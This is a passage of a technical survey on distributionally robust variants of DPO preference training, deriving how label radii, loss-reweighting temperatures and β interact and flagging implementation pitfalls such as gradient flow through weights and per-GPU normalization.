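Chi-squared and KL balls around a certain label contain only that label. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use a Wasserstein distance instead, with a cost of 1 for reversing a label. The distance from "y⁺ is certainly preferred" is then simply the probability of a reversed label, and ρ is the largest share of the label's probability that the adversary may reverse. It reverses the full share when the margin is positive and nothing when the margin is negative, so the loss on a pair is

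log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ · max(m, 0).

Jian and Yang prove that the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ) when ρ is below one half and zero otherwise. In the first case, the best h is logit(1 − ρ)/β, the same pattern as for DPO-PRO. TPO has other radii for other kinds of shift, but the label radius can be used without them. Jian and Yang searched label radii from 0.001 to 0.2 with β fixed at 0.1, which gives a best h from 69 down to 13.9.

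Without a label radius, a pair with a single recorded winner has no finite best h at any β. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls a related weakness of hard labels the vanishing-KL problem. With any positive label radius, the optimum is finite and inversely proportional to β, so β has an effect on the fitted model that does not depend on when training stops.

However, the two settings become partly interchangeable. Every recorded winner has the same best h, so ρ = 0.2 with β = 0.1 gives the same target, 13.9, as ρ = 0.059 with β = 0.2. A grid search over both settings would contain many near-duplicates that differ mainly in how quickly training approaches the target and how the model compromises between conflicting pairs.

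Conflicting labels also lower the radius at which learning stops. Suppose y₁ is the recorded winner in a share q of comparisons between the same two responses. Minimizing the summed losses gives a margin of logit(q(1 − ρ)). Learning stops when this margin reaches zero, at ρ = 1 − 1/(2q). This radius is 0.375 for q = 0.8, 0.29 for q = 0.7 and 0.09 for q = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for an isolated pair. Jian and Yang's propositions cover the isolated pair, and this extension follows from their loss.

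### Label smoothing as a radius

Conservative DPO, an older remedy for noisy labels, has nearly the same effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits it to Eric Mitchell, who gave it that name in 2023. It trains on each pair twice, with weight 1 − ε for the given label and weight ε for the reversed one. The loss simplifies to log(1 + e^(−m)) + εm, which equals TPO's label loss with ρ = ε when the margin m is positive. The best h is therefore logit(1 − ε)/β.

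When the model orders a pair wrongly, TPO's penalty is zero, so the pair pushes as hard as in plain DPO. Smoothing subtracts ε from the push at every margin, as Chowdhury and colleagues show, so it also slows the correction of mistakes. On conflicting labels, smoothing pulls the fitted preference toward one half. When 80% of the labels favour y₁, smoothing with ε = 0.1 fits a preference of 74%, and TPO with ρ = 0.1 fits 72%. At β = 0.1, these give h = 10.5 and h = 9.4. Smoothing never pulls the preference all the way to one half, so a developer who worries about a radius erasing weak preferences might prefer it.

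When DPO-PRO runs on smoothed binary labels, as proposed in its paper, the smoothing rate ε and the radius ρ merge into a single rate for positive margins, ε + √(ρε(1 − ε)). With both at 0.1, the merged rate is 0.195, and the best h at β = 0.1 is 14.2. The developer is then tuning ε, ρ and β to set one number, the best h.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects to conservative DPO because that method fits the data distribution accurately. In the paper's example, the fitted model puts its mode in a low-reward region, while plain DPO can put probability on high-reward responses. The paper proposes scaling each pair's gradient by the strength of its label, so a pair labeled 0.95 keeps almost its full gradient and one labeled 0.55 keeps little. This reduces an uncertain pair's influence without lowering its target. DPO-PRO at ρ = 0 has the same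 soft-label loss as conservative DPO, so the objection applies to it as well, and a positive radius lowers the target further.

Chowdhury and colleagues object to smoothing on more basic grounds. If labels flip at random with a known probability ε, the flips have already weakened the preferences in the data, and smoothing weakens them again. Suppose 80% of people prefer y₁ and a tenth of the labels flip, so that 74% of the recorded labels favour it. At β = 0.1, the correct value of h is 13.9, but plain DPO fits 10.5, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers that to 8.1. Their method, rDPO, corrects the bias by adding ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push on every pair, and on average it recovers 13.9.

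Their experiments support this for random flips. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, the mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. On dialogue data with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, rDPO improved on the fine-tuned model's win rate by 51%, plain DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%.

rDPO has costs of its own. By Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as plain DPO on clean data, which is 1.6 times at a 10% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. On a pair with a single label, its loss also has no lower limit, so the result depends on conflicting labels or early stopping. Kim and colleagues regard a known flip rate as a strong assumption that real data may not meet.

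Whether a radius is appropriate depends on what the developer knows about the label errors. If labels were flipped at random at a known rate, the model should fit the preferences more strongly than the observed labels alone would justify. A radius is better suited to preferences that may have shifted in an unknown direction, but it also weakens the correct preferences.

### Setting the label radius from calibration data

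Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, derive the label radius from data. They train a pilot model on some of the labelled pairs and use others to calibrate prediction sets. The prediction set for a new pair contains the labels that are plausible given the pilot model's past errors. The final model trains on pairs without labels. If the prediction set contains one label, the loss is the same as TPO's, with ε = γ/α in place of ρ, where γ is the error rate allowed for the prediction sets and α is the error rate allowed for the reward ranges those sets imply. If the set contains both labels or neither, the best margin is zero.

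The optimum for a pair with one plausible label is thus logit(1 − γ/α)/β, and γ must be below α/2 for the model to learn anything from the pair. Lowering γ shrinks ε but also enlarges the prediction sets, so more pairs may get both labels and a margin of zero. Liu and colleagues note that their error bound therefore need not change monotonically with γ. They also prove that the bias caused by the sets can persist however many unlabelled pairs the final stage uses.

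These numbers still need checking after calibration. The main experiments, on rankings of six responses, used β = 0.1, α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20. Rankings have a more complicated optimum, but with pairs, γ/α = 0.67 would make the best margin zero for every pair, whatever the value of β.

### A radius on the reward of each response

A developer can also place the uncertainty one step earlier, on the rewards. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response y a radius κ(y) and assume that its true reward lies within κ(y) of the estimate. The worst case subtracts the full radius, so the best model is

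π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − κ(y))/β).

For two responses, this gives h = (r₁ − r₂ − κ₁ + κ₂)/β. Because β divides the radii as well as the rewards, a given κ has a larger effect when β is smaller. If κ is 0.3 higher for y₁ than for y₂, h falls by 3 at β = 0.1 and by 0.6 at β = 0.5. If we view the KL penalty as a game against an adversary, the protections from κ and β add up, because the adversary can subtract κ(y) from a response's reward in addition to what β already allows.

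κ can reverse a preference, whereas a label radius can only shrink the margin to zero. If y₁ has a reward 0.2 higher but a radius 0.3 larger, the best h at β = 0.1 is −1, and the model moves toward the lower-reward response because the data support it better.

Ahmed and colleagues build κ from a graph that links the responses to a prompt, with each link weighted by the number of times annotators compared the two responses. A response with few comparisons gets a larger radius. For example, if annotators compared A with B ten times and B with C once, C's radius is about 1.9 times B's. But if the data contain only two responses for a prompt, the formula gives both the same radius however often annotators compared them. Equal radii cancel, so h does not change. Most DPO datasets have only one pair per prompt, so this construction would leave their fitted preferences unchanged.

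The robust model is the DPO model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and then rescaled, so a developer can try several radii without retraining. The evidence for the method is thin. In a small grid world, the robust version earned a 6.9% higher return than DPO. The language-model test replaced κ with a score of how ambiguous the preferences were, and preference accuracy stayed at 58%.

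### Whether to guard only the labels

Kim and colleagues apply the radius only to labels, for two reasons. First, earlier robust versions of DPO guard against changes in the whole joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Kim and colleagues argue that this lets the adversary put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, which makes training overly cautious and slows improvement on the data the model will actually see. Second, they argue that developers control how prompts and responses are collected and can reduce uncertainty about them with more data, but that more data does not remove disagreement between people, inconsistent answers or the errors of automated judges.

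The claim about caution is correct when both methods use the same radius ρ. If each label's distribution changes by a divergence of at most ρ and the prompts and responses stay fixed, the joint distribution also changes by at most ρ, because its chi-squared or KL divergence is the average of the label divergences over the pairs. The joint ball therefore contains every change that the label ball allows, and its worst-case loss is at least as high. But a developer who finds the joint version too cautious can choose a smaller radius.

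The objection about unlikely prompts is stronger for a Wasserstein ball, where the adversary can put weight on prompts the data never covered, than for a KL ball, where it can only reweight prompts already in the data. Even with a KL ball, it can give a rare prompt a lot of weight. In either case, a prompt that is rare in training may be common among later users, and a developer without deployment data cannot tell which rare prompts are irrelevant.

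More data also reduces the uncertainty about prompts only if the new data resemble deployment. A developer who collects another million film-review prompts learns nothing about how people will ask medical questions. Jian and Yang base their reply on this kind of change. They distinguish shifts in the mix of user groups, in the prompts within a group and in the preferences themselves. They argue that robustness to one of these leaves a model exposed to the other two. If medical questions make up 3% of the training pairs and 30% of later use, a label radius does not correct the difference, because every pair keeps equal weight.

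Jian and Yang's TPO keeps the response pairs fixed and gives each of the three shifts its own radius instead of returning to a single joint ball, so the adversary cannot use its label budget on prompts. This meets part of Kim and colleagues' objection but requires more tuning. Jian and Yang's search ranges for the radii and related settings contain 640 combinations, all at β = 0.1, so their results cannot show how the best radii change with β. Dong warns that conservatism can reduce average utility, and each of the three radii can be set too conservatively.

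The two papers classify Dr. DPO, the reweighting method of Wu and colleagues, differently. Kim and colleagues treat it as robust to shifts in the joint distribution, while Jian and Yang list it as robust only to changes in preferences. The formula supports Kim and colleagues' classification, because giving a pair more weight makes its prompt, responses and label all count for more. With one recorded winner per pair, the weights cannot separate a shift in the prompts from a shift in the preferences.

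## Adding a radius or temperature over preference pairs

To prepare a model for users who ask a different mix of questions, a method has to reweight the preference pairs or change their text. Xu and colleagues built one algorithm of each kind. KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with high losses, and WDPO penalizes a model whose loss would change a lot if the text changed slightly. Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, also reweights pairs but favours those with low losses.

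Each method adds a second setting alongside β. Because the loss on every pair depends on β, the same value of the second setting can have almost no effect at one β and a drastic effect at another. The calculations below derive this interaction from the published formulas. The sweeps in these papers do not test it because they change one setting at a time.

### KLDPO: more weight on high-loss pairs

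At each training step, KLDPO computes the DPO loss of every pair in the batch and gives pair i a weight proportional to

exp((lossᵢ − mean loss)/τ).

It then scales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. These are the exponential weights of the KL dual, with a τ that the developer chooses in advance. The algorithm does not use a radius.

Subtracting the mean loss divides every weight by the same number, so it makes no difference once the weights are scaled to sum to one. It matters only if a developer leaves out that scaling. The weights then sum to more than one, by a margin that grows as the losses spread out, which acts like an unplanned increase in the learning rate.

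Which pairs are weighted together matters more. When a large model is trained, each batch is split across several GPUs, and each GPU may hold only a few pairs. Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all GPUs before computing the weights, so that each pair is weighted against the whole batch. They used batches of 64 pairs for GPT-2 and 128 for the Llama models. Collecting losses across GPUs does not help with gradient accumulation, in which one GPU processes a batch in several parts. The GPT-2 runs used two parts. If the code weights each part separately, each pair is weighted against only 31 others, and the largest possible implied radius drops from log 64 = 4.16 to log 32 = 3.47.

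A developer also has to decide whether the gradient passes through the weights, which the printed algorithm leaves open. The KL dual requires treating them as constants, because the gradient of τ log E[exp(loss/τ)] is exactly the weighted average of the pairs' gradients. Standard software applied to Σ wᵢ lossᵢ will differentiate the weights as well, unless the developer detaches them. This multiplies each pair's weight by

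1 + (lossᵢ − L)/τ,

where L is the weighted loss. In the earlier four-pair example at τ = 0.5, L is 1.048, and the multiplier is 1.53 for pair D and −1.00 for pair A. Training would then lower the margin on A, a pair that the model already orders correctly. When the weights are nearly equal, the mistake has about the same effect as halving τ. Coding the loss as τ log E[exp(loss/τ)] avoids it.

### Dr. DPO: more weight on low-loss pairs

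Dr. DPO uses the same formula with the sign of the temperature reversed:

batch loss = −β′ log E[exp(−loss/β′)].

Wu and colleagues compute this with one extra line of code after the usual per-pair losses. The resulting gradient weights each pair in proportion to exp(−loss/β′). β′ is a temperature over pairs, not a second KL penalty, despite its name.

Their example has two pairs, one with a correct label and a loss of 0.1, and one with a flipped label and a loss of 1.0. Dr. DPO at β′ = 0.1 gives them weights of about 2 and 0 (equal weights would be 1), so the flipped pair has almost no effect on training. KLDPO at τ = 0.1 gives them weights of about 0 and 2, so it trains almost entirely on the flipped pair. At its default of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO gives weights of 1.42 and 0.58.

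The Dr. DPO objective of Wu and colleagues selects the distribution near the training data that maximizes the average log-likelihood of the labels. Log-likelihood is the negative of the loss, so this is the distribution on which the model already does best, not the worst case, as Wu and colleagues call it. KLDPO is trained against the least favourable nearby data, whereas Dr. DPO treats the most favourable nearby data as the true data, which is sensible if most high-loss pairs have wrong labels.

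Since Dr. DPO is KLDPO with τ = −β′, 1/τ describes both methods. It is zero for plain DPO, positive for KLDPO and negative for Dr. DPO. A developer who does not know whether the high-loss pairs are valuable or wrong could therefore sweep 1/τ through zero, for example over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 10.

Plain DPO pushes harder on pairs with low margins, through the factor σ(−m) in its gradient. Near a margin of zero, lowering a pair's margin by 0.1 raises the push on it by about 5%. The same change raises the push by about 10% in KLDPO at τ = 1 and by about 75% at τ = 0.1. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 cancels this effect near zero, because it weights each pair in proportion to σ(m), which makes the push proportional to σ(m)σ(−m). In general, Dr. DPO pushes hardest at a margin of −log β′, which is 0 for β′ = 1, 0.7 for β′ = 0.5 and 2.3 for β′ = 0.1. It therefore pushes little on a pair with a large negative margin,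 and the model may keep ordering that pair wrongly.

Dr. DPO at β′ = 0.5 cuts pair D's share of the gradient from 63% to 16% in the four-pair example, where KLDPO's weights raised that share.

Dr. DPO also limits how much a single pair can dominate. The loss cannot fall below zero, so at β′ = 1 no pair can have more than twice the weight of a pair with zero margin. In KLDPO, a single pair with a very high loss can take nearly all the weight at any τ, because the loss has no upper limit.

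### Which direction the evidence favours

Each group tested its method on the kind of problem the method suits. Wu and colleagues flipped labels at random in the training data and tested on clean data. Xu and colleagues changed the preferences after training, as in one experiment where the training labels mostly favoured text expressing fear and the evaluation shifted step by step toward anger.

The way Xu and colleagues built preference pairs for their larger runs also favoured KLDPO. They sampled ten responses per prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. These labels always agree with the reward model, so a high loss seldom comes from a labelling error. On data with ordinary labelling errors, KLDPO would give those errors extra weight.

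Dr. DPO has the opposite weakness, because it relies on the margin to identify good labels. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives counterexamples from a model trained by DPO at β = 0.1. One pair had a large margin although its label looked close to flipped, and another had a small margin although its rejected response was clearly worse. Dr. DPO would keep the doubtful pair at a high weight and reduce the weight of the sound one. These are single examples, chosen to argue against β-DPO's use of the margin to judge data quality, so they do not show how often this happens.

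### WDPO: a penalty on sensitivity to the text

A Wasserstein ambiguity set allows new text as well as new weights. Searching over all nearby text is impractical, so Xu and colleagues rely on an approximation. With n training pairs and a radius of order 1/√n, the worst-case loss is close to the plain DPO loss plus

ρₒ · √(average of ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖²).

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes. Tokens are integers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. The algorithm instead computes the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. A small change to these vectors may not correspond to any real sentence. Dong lists a related limitation, that the cost of moving text may not match what people regard as similar.

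WDPO needs a second gradient computation at each step. For this reason, Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their 8-billion-parameter model.

TPO, Jian and Yang's method with three radii, contains both kinds of protection. For the prompt radius, it uses several steps of gradient ascent to search for the worst change to the prompt's embedding, while the two responses stay fixed. For the group radius, it gives more weight to whole groups of pairs with high losses. In the main experiments, these groups were six clusters that an algorithm found from the embeddings. TPO carries the group weights over from one batch to the next, while KLDPO computes new weights for every batch.

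| Method | Setting | Moves away from plain DPO as the setting | Pairs that gain weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | τ | falls | Pairs with high losses |
| KL ball with fixed radius | ρ | rises | Pairs with high losses |
| Dr. DPO | β′ | falls | Pairs with low losses |
| WDPO | ρₒ | rises | None; the penalty is largest where the loss is most sensitive to the text |
| TPO, prompt radius | ρ for prompts | rises | None; the prompt embeddings change |
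| TPO, group radius | ρ for groups | rises | All pairs in groups with high losses |
| DPO-PRO | ρ | rises | None; the label probabilities change |

The same ideas appear outside DPO. Zhu and colleagues describe work by Sahu and Wells (2025) that adds an ambiguity set to REBEL, another preference-learning method. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and chi-squared sets to spans of tokens during reinforcement learning, so it can upweight parts of a response separately.

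### Why the weights depend on β/τ

When the margin is small, the DPO loss is nearly a straight line:

loss ≈ log 2 − βh/2.

The standard deviation of the losses is therefore about β/2 times the standard deviation of h. Putting the approximation into KLDPO's weights gives

weight proportional to exp(−(β/2τ) · h).

β and τ appear only as a ratio, so doubling β has the same effect on the weights as halving τ. The same holds for β/β′ in Dr. DPO, with the sign reversed.

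To see how unequal the weights become, suppose that h has a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The logarithms of the weights are then normal with standard deviation k = βs/(2τ). Two standard results for such weights give the effective sample size and the implied radius:

effective sample size ≈ n · exp(−k²), implied radius ≈ k²/2 = Var(loss)/(2τ²).

The radius formula also holds approximately for other distributions of h when k is small. Both formulas fail for large k in a finite batch, because the effective sample size cannot fall below one pair and the radius cannot exceed log n.

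The table uses β = 0.01 and a batch of 128. The values of s are illustrative.

| τ | k at s = 10 | Implied radius at s = 10 | Effective sample at s = 10 | Effective sample at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 10 | close to the ceiling of 4.85 | roughly one pair | 37% |

With s = 10, setting τ = 1 gives practically plain DPO, while setting τ = 0.005 trains on roughly one pair per batch. The useful range between these values is narrow. At τ = 0.1, raising β from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the effective sample size from 78% to 37%.

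Xu and colleagues used temperatures of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 on the Llama models with β = 0.01, so the ratio τ/β was 10, 5, 1 and 0.5. A developer who copies τ = 0.05 into a run with β = 0.1 gets a ratio of 0.5, the same as at the lowest temperature in the paper. Keeping the original ratio of 5 would require τ = 0.5.

This conversion assumes that h has the same spread at both values of β. That is plausible early in training with Adam, which largely cancels the effect of β on the step size, but it becomes less accurate as the model fits the data. A fitted 73% preference has a margin of 1, and therefore the same loss, at any β. If the model fit every pair, the spread of the losses would no longer depend on β, and the weights would depend on τ alone. Most runs probably stop before that point, so scaling τ in full proportion to β is likely to overcorrect in long runs.

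The weights also affect the spread of h. KLDPO gives the most weight to the pairs with the lowest h, which tends to narrow the spread and make the weights more equal again. Dr. DPO gives those pairs the least weight, which tends to widen the spread.

### How large is the spread of h?

The right temperature depends heavily on the spread of h, and published measurements of that spread are hard to find. The KL divergence from the reference model is a rough guide, because it is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses. With β = 0.1 and 40% of the labels flipped, Wu and colleagues measured a divergence of 8.32 for DPO and 7.96 for Dr. DPO. A log-ratio of 8 means training made a response about 3,000 times more likely.

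Since h is the difference between two such log-ratios, a spread of about 10 is a reasonable guess for dialogue data. It is only a guess because the preference pairs contain responses from the dataset, not from the trained model, and because we can't calculate a spread from an average alone.

Longer responses could produce a much larger spread. Kruzhilov's measurement of 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 adds up to 108 over a 200-token response. If h had a spread of 100 at that β, the margins would have a spread of 1, and KLDPO would concentrate on a few pairs even at τ = 0.1. Every DPO implementation already computes h for the loss, so logging its standard deviation takes almost no extra computation and would replace this guess with a measurement.

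### Fixing τ or fixing ρ

At the start of training, every pair has the same loss, so KLDPO weights them equally at any temperature. As the losses spread out, the implied radius grows with their variance. At β = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.005 when the spread of h is 2, 0.03 when it is 5, 0.125 when it is 10 and 0.5 when it is 20. Across these four cases, the effective sample falls from 99% to 37%. The radius therefore changes during a run with fixed τ, and the amount of robustness depends on how long training lasts.

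The radius can also shrink. If the model eventually fits nearly every pair, the losses all approach zero and the weights become equal again.

Fixing ρ removes this drift but requires a new τ for every batch. The rule for small radii sets τ to twice the standard deviation of the losses when ρ = 0.125. At β = 0.01, τ is 0.05 when the spread of h is 5 and 0.1 when it is 10. The effective sample size is about exp(−2ρ) of the batch, or 78%, in both cases.

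Fixing ρ also lets a developer change β without retuning the radius, as long as margins are small. In that case, doubling β doubles the spread of the losses, which doubles τ and leaves β/τ unchanged, so β has no direct effect on the weights. If τ is fixed instead, changing β alters the weights.

Early in training, a fixed ρ can make the weights follow mostly noise. If the losses differ only in the third decimal place, τ drops to a few thousandths and reweighting still reduces the effective sample size by the full 22%. With a fixed τ, such small differences barely change the weights.

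Jian and Yang faced the same choice for TPO's prompt radius and fixed the penalty γ, which corresponds to τ. They describe solving for γ at each step as "computationally prohibitive". That is fair for a Wasserstein set, where every trial value of γ requires a new search for the worst embeddings. With a KL set, once the model has computed the losses in a batch, finding τ only requires solving one equation in one unknown. The implied radius falls steadily as τ rises, so a few dozen rounds of bisection on 128 losses are enough.

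TPO combines the two approaches by also limiting how far each embedding can move, so that no pair uses more than the chosen radius. An untested equivalent for KLDPO would be to run at a fixed τ and raise it only when the implied radius exceeds a limit. This would keep the weights nearly equal while the losses are similar and prevent them from collapsing onto a few pairs later.

The theory behind KLDPO assumes a fixed ρ, but the algorithm fixes τ. Xu and colleagues show, for a simplified class of models, that the error in the fitted parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. Their KLDPO bound also contains the factor exp(L/(4τ)), where L is the largest possible loss and τ is the lowest temperature allowed in the dual problem. L is at least log 2, so the factor is at least 5.7 at τ = 0.1, 32 at τ = 0.05 and about 10¹⁵ at τ = 0.005.

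A bound of that size offers no protection at the lowest temperature in their experiments. It is also loose, because adding a constant to every loss increases L without changing the weights. A developer therefore can't use the bound to determine which temperature is too low.

### How WDPO's penalty scales with β

WDPO's penalty depends on β more strongly than the formula suggests, because of a change that Xu and colleagues made to run it on several GPUs. The original penalty takes the square root of an average over the batch. Each GPU holds only a few pairs, so its own average is noisy. They removed the square root, which lets each pair contribute its own term:

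loss on a pair = DPO loss + ρₒ · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖².

They justify the change by noting that √x is less than x when x is above 1, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the original. When x is below 1, the inequality reverses and the new penalty is smaller. For example, if the gradient norm is 0.1, the original penalty is 0.1ρₒ and the new one is 0.01ρₒ.

A small β makes gradient norms below 1 more likely. By the chain rule, the gradient norm on a pair is β · σ(−m) · G, where G is the norm of the gradient of h with respect to the input. At a margin of m = 0, this is βG/2, which exceeds 1 only when G is above 20 at β = 0.1, or above 200 at β = 0.01.

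Suppose, for illustration, that G is 50. At β = 0.1, the gradient norm is 2.5, so the original penalty is 2.5ρₒ and the squared penalty is 6.25ρₒ. At β = 0.01, the penalties are 0.25ρₒ and 0.0625ρₒ. Reducing β by a factor of 10 divides the original penalty by 10 and the squared penalty by 100, so the squared penalty goes from 2.5 times the original to a quarter of it.

The DPO gradient is proportional to β near the reference model. The original penalty would therefore have about the same influence relative to the DPO loss at any β, while the squared penalty's relative influence is proportional to β. A developer who divides β by ten has to multiply ρₒ by ten to keep the squared penalty's influence constant. Xu and colleagues used ρₒ = 0.01 and 0.005 for the Llama models at β = 0.01. Whether those penalties were large enough to matter depends on G, which a developer would have to measure.

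Squaring also changes the meaning of ρₒ. Suppose an adversary can move the embedding by any vector δ, but (γ/2)‖δ‖² is subtracted from its gain, as in TPO without the limit on distance. For small moves, its maximum net gain is ‖gradient‖²/(2γ), which is the squared WDPO penalty with ρₒ = 1/(2γ). The implemented ρₒ therefore acts as an inverse penalty coefficient, like 1/τ in KLDPO, rather than as a radius. The implied move has length 2ρₒ times the gradient norm, so it shrinks when β falls and as training lowers σ(−m). If a pair's margin rises from 0 to 3 and G stays the same, the squared penalty falls to less than 1% of its initial value, while the original penalty would fall to about 9%.

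The penalty's starting value depends on whether the gradient passes through the reference model, whose log-probabilities are part of h and depend on the same text. If the gradient passes through both models with matching embeddings, it cancels exactly at the start of training, and the penalty begins at zero. If it passes only through the trained model, as when the code computes the reference log-probabilities in advance, the penalty is active from the first step. Two implementations with the same β and ρₒ can therefore apply different amounts of regularization while the model is still close to its reference.

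## Checking that the robust weights change anything

A KLDPO or Dr. DPO run can finish with almost the same model as plain DPO. The weights may stay nearly equal throughout training, or they may be very unequal but the model fits every pair anyway. The loss falls normally in both cases, so a developer has to check for the problem separately.

### Equal weights

The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so at the first step the weights are equal at any temperature. A developer can test the code by checking that the effective sample size at that step equals the batch size and the implied radius is zero. If not, there is an unintended difference between the two models, perhaps because dropout is active in one of them. Low temperatures magnify such differences. At τ = 0.005, an error of 0.005 in one pair's loss multiplies its weight by 2.7.

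Later in training, the weights stay nearly equal if τ is much larger than the standard deviation of the losses. If the losses are roughly normal, the effective sample size is 99% of the batch when τ is ten times the standard deviation and 89% when it is three times. When τ is ten times the standard deviation, a pair whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 10% more weight than a pair with average loss. Because the weights depend on β/τ, lowering β at a fixed τ can unintentionally make them nearly equal.

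The number of pairs weighted together also matters. If eight GPUs hold 16 pairs each and the code scales the weights to sum to one on each GPU, every GPU's pairs get an eighth of the total weight, even if one GPU holds most of the difficult pairs. When m pairs are weighted together and the reweighting is mild, the implied radius averages (1 − 1/m) times its value for a very large batch, because losses vary less around the mean of a small group than around the overall mean. This factor is 94% for 16 pairs, 75% for four and 50% for two. With one pair, the weight is always 1 and the method is plain DPO at every τ. Small groups reduce robustness more at low temperatures, because no pair can have more than m times the average weight.

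Gathering the losses from all GPUs, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids this problem only if the scaling sum, Σ exp(loss/τ), also runs over all GPUs. They describe gathering as a way to average the loss over the full batch, but the mean has no effect on the scaled weights. If a program gathers the losses only to compute their mean and then scales the weights separately on each GPU, the weights are the same as they would be without gathering.

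Losses that are robust only to uncertainty in the labels can also reduce to plain DPO, as DPO-PRO does when the data record only which response won, but this reduction does not involve pair weights.

### Unequal weights in a model that fits every pair

Weights matter when a model can't fit all of its training data. A straight line fitted to curved data must miss some points, and the weights determine which. A neural network with more parameters than training examples may be able to fit all of them, in which case the weights don't change its fit to those examples.

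Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training with equal weights. Their result covers methods that change the weights at every step, as KLDPO does, provided that the weights settle at positive values. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. Each update is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so the parameters can move only within the space that those vectors span. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every example, so weighted training reaches the same parameters as ERM from the same starting point.

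Zhai and colleagues compared plain training, fixed importance weights and group DRO on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever group of examples has the higher loss. All three methods reached the same parameters. They also proved a theorem that extends the result to very wide neural networks.

DPO uses the logistic loss, which has no finite minimizer when the model can order every pair correctly. The parameters keep growing, but their direction settles. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) studied this case for importance weights, and Zhai and colleagues extended it to changing weights in linear models. The final direction maximizes the smallest margin for parameters of a given size and doesn't depend on the weights. KLDPO meets the condition of Zhai and colleagues' theorem if it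 fits the data, because its weights become equal as all the losses approach zero.

In the log-linear models that Xu and colleagues use for their theory of KLDPO, h is a linear function of the parameters. β multiplies every margin by the same number, so, like τ, it does not change the final direction of the parameters. If such a model can order every pair correctly and trains for long enough, neither β nor τ affects which of two responses it comes to favour, and only the length of training determines how strongly it favours that response. This is a deduction from the theorem. KLDPO's theory excludes the limit of long training by bounding the size of the parameters, but the training algorithm has no such bound.

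Real runs may stop long before this limit. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs with 17 different class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but it had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. After a majority vote over nine random seeds for each weighting, an average of 82% of the 17 models agreed on the label of a test image. Models that differed only in their seed agreed 78% of the time. The effect also faded in BERT, a small language model that Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, but with the more extreme weights this took over 100 passes, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

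*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that in a training run of limited length, the benefit of weighting depends on how the weights change the margins and how well they balance the training data against the target data.

Byrd and Lipton also found that flipping 5% of the labels did not make the weights matter, because the network could still fit the flipped examples. Leaving examples out did change the model. Dr. DPO comes close to leaving a pair out when the pair's margin becomes very negative, because it then gives the pair almost no weight. The theorem may therefore not apply to Dr. DPO, since it requires every weight to stay above zero.

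### Reweighting as a larger β

If labellers disagree about the same two responses, no model can fit every label, and KLDPO does change the result. But changing β might have had the same effect. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that training on the worst reweighting in a KL ball gives the same solutions as plain training with a steeper loss. They also showed that a model flexible enough to represent any function learns the classifier that is optimal for the original training data.

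For KLDPO with a fixed τ, the steeper loss is easy to write down. Minimizing τ log E[exp(loss/τ)] is the same as minimizing the plain average of (1 + e^(−m))^(1/τ). Suppose that a share q of the labels favours y₁ over y₂, and that the model can fit each pair of responses separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best h = logit(q) / (β(1 + 1/τ)).

This is plain DPO's best h with β replaced by β(1 + 1/τ), so under the formula's assumptions, lowering τ has the same effect as raising β. At β = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the effective β is 0.3. For q = 0.8, h drops from 13.9 to 4.6, and the preferred response stays the same. The formula follows from the KLDPO objective, but neither Hu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues give it. It assumes weights computed over the whole dataset, whereas KLDPO computes them batch by batch.

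Hu and colleagues blame this result partly on the adversary's freedom to give each example its own weight. They instead choose groups in advance and give all examples in a group the same weight. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. On one dataset, images of letters, the error rate after an adversary changed the mix of classes was 36.6% for plain training, 34.7% for reweighting individual examples and 22.5% for reweighting groups. Without the shift, the error rate was 14.3% for plain training and 19.3% for reweighting groups.

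TPO's group radius and Group Robust Preference Optimization apply the same idea to preference pairs. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes the latter as alternating between updating the model and raising the weights of groups with high losses. Groups let the weights protect meaningful subsets of the data, but Zhai and colleagues' theorem also applies to group weights, so they can still become irrelevant if the model fits every pair.

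### The regularization that weights need

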